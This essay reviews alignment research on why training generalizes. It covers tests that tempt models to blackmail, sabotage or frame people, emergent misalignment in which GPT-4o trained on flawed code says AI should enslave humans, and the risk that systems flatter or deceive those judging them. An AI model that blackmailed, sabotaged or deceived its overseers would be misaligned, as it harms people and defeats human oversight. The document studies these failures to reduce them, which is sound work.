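In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train Anthropic's models to avoid a more serious kind of misconduct. Their tests are fictional scenarios designed to get a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct after different kinds of training.

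| Training examples | Size (tokens) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more explicit ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, in a larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

About 10,000 examples of correct behaviour made little difference, although they closely resembled the test. Adding the reasons for the behaviour made a large difference. In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it. These examples resembled the test least, but they worked as well as a set 28 times as large and gave the best results on a broader audit of misbehaviour. The quality of the advice was crucial. Misconduct was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement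 of how Claude should act and why.

A model that learns only to refuse scenarios with a certain surface form is like a probe that has learned a template. Teaching the model the reasons for refusing may help, because the same reason can apply to cases that look nothing alike.

Other experiments train models on documents instead of conversations. *Claude's Constitution* describes Claude in terms such as "virtue" partly because Anthropic expects a model trained on human text to reason with human concepts. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AI systems, cut one model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In related runs, the benefit of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning (training by reward). Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report that models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different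 values, depending on which documents about intended behaviour they were trained on beforehand.

The evidence from other groups is mixed. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that extra documents about misbehaving AI systems made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI systems made them behave better. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the harm from the same documents about misbehaving AI tended to disappear once a model had been trained to reason. It also reports that neither kind of document made much difference on more realistic tests. The models, documents and later training all differ between the two studies, so it's hard to say which result is more typical.

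Anthropic's staff differ in emphasis. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results on advice and reasons, because Kutasov and colleagues were reporting the methods that worked best, and their simplest method also generalized poorly. Lindsey also warns that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. If that continues, researchers will have to rely more on reading activations, and the weaknesses of moral probes will matter more.

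### When narrow training has broad effects

Bad behaviour sometimes spreads much more easily than good. In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated ways. In the best-known experiment, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, including that AI systems should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the training prompts included an explanation that the flawed code was for a security class.

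Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of misalignment in the activations of smaller models they had trained on bad advice. They used difference of means to find a direction in one model, and deleting that direction greatly reduced misalignment in models trained on other kinds of bad advice. This is some of the best evidence that something broad and roughly linear governs a model's moral behavior, and that narrow training can change it.

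It is less clear whether that direction encodes right and wrong. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Owain Evans, director of the research group TruthfulAI, suggests that training changes the model's conception of the character it is playing. A novelist who writes a villain doesn't forget that murder is wrong. If so, a misaligned model may keep its moral knowledge and only stop acting on it. Giving such a model the Dana scenario in both forms could test this. If it still judged that entering the false figure was wrong but did so far more often, its moral knowledge would have survived.

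The idea of a character may also explain why bad examples spread further than good ones. Treat each training example as evidence about which of two characters the model is playing:

new odds = old odds × Pr(example | character A) / Pr(example | character B)

If a malicious character would slip a flaw into someone's code 90% of the time and a decent one 1% of the time, a single example of doing so multiplies the odds of malice by 90. If a decent character resists an obvious temptation 95% of the time, and a schemer who wants to look good does so 80% of the time, an example of resisting multiplies the odds of decency by only about 1.2. Adding sincere and detailed reasons to that example would separate the two characters better, which fits what Kutasov and colleagues found. These probabilities are invented, and real training doesn't update a model this neatly.

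Physical errors can set off the same process. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that training a model to give wrong advice about car maintenance could make it broadly misaligned. A false statement about brakes is a physical error, but giving it to a driver as advice is also morally wrong, and the model seems to have generalized from the moral wrong. To compare how physical and moral errors generalize, researchers would need false physical statements that harm nobody and reveal nothing about the speaker's motives, such as honest mistakes about the weight of museum pieces.

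In a summary of the interview, Qureshi adds that stronger models are more vulnerable than weaker ones. Their misalignment can also do more damage, because they better understand the consequences of their actions and can carry out more sophisticated plans. Stronger models usually know more about morality too, so moral knowledge doesn't seem to protect them.

### How people find and correct errors

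Physical tests can expose errors in physical knowledge, but there seems to be no equivalent test for moral errors. If a model and all its trainers think that a shelf will hold 50 kilograms, someone can load the shelf and find out. If they all wrongly think that some practice is acceptable, no instrument will show the error, and only more human judgment can correct it.

A simple model shows what this costs. Let each person's rating be

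rating = truth + shared bias + individual error

Averaging over n people shrinks the individual errors by a factor of √n but doesn't reduce the bias they share. Suppose 100 people guess the weight of a crate, all tend to guess 4 kilograms too high, and their individual errors are typically 10 kilograms. Their average will be too high by 4 kilograms, give or take 1. With 10,000 people, it will still be too high by 4 kilograms, give or take 0.1. Weighing the crate would reveal the bias, but there is no scale for checking a moral rating, and some philosophers would say there is no true value to check it against.

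If moral knowledge means knowledge of what people judge right or wrong, observation can correct it, just as it can correct physical commonsense. For example, a survey can test the belief that most Norwegians disapprove of eating whale. The two kinds of knowledge differ in this respect only when designers decide that an AI system should act on those judgments, or on some improved version of them. The problem is then choosing the right target, not how a model encodes knowledge.

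Moral views also rest on facts. People who learn that an animal feels pain, or that a punishment doesn't deter crime, often change their minds about what is acceptable. Further human judgment can also improve on earlier judgment, because victims notice wrongs that everyone else has overlooked, and people from different societies have different biases, which partly cancel when they argue. The contrast with physical knowledge is also weaker in language models, because they learned physics from human descriptions rather than from handling objects.

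Even so, optimizing against a moral probe is more dangerous than optimizing against a physical one. If a system pushes a physical probe too far, the shelf it builds breaks, whatever anyone thinks of it. With a moral probe, only human judgment can reveal the failure, and by then the system may have flattered or persuaded the people judging it. Wentworth similarly argues that trying out training objectives and keeping those that seem to work selects for systems that look right to the people checking them, and does nothing to detect deception.

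Better tests can reduce the problem but not remove it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods against ten failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the failures on a held-out benchmark and in longer audits, and outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks so that they could judge fixes by an objective score rather than a person's fallible judgment. But people wrote the benchmarks and decided what counts as deception. If they shared a blind spot, the scores would reflect it, and the agents would optimize for those scores very efficiently.

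### If the two encodings were identical

Even if the missing experiments showed that models encode wrongness exactly as they encode weight, with equally clean directions that transfer and steer equally well, the flattery example would not change, since it never mentions morality. The two Llama models would still differ in whether they act on their judgments, because tuning created that difference after the encoding was in place. Designers would still have to decide whose moral judgments to use, with no way to check them as a scale checks judgments of weight. Barnett's critics could accept the result without changing their position.

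Finding that language models encode moral and physical knowledge the same way would help most with accuracy on new cases and with deciding how hard to optimize for a probe's score. Researchers could practice first on physical properties, where they can check the outcome. They might train a system to design crates that score high on a heaviness probe, build the crates in a simulator, and record how far the score can rise before the crates stop getting heavier. If moral directions behaved the same way, that limit would be a reasonable first guess for a wrongness probe.

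If moral directions shift with the speaker or follow valence, a method that passes every physical test could still fail on moral ones. Researchers would then have to find its limits by testing it on moral cases directly, using human judgment to decide when it had gone wrong.
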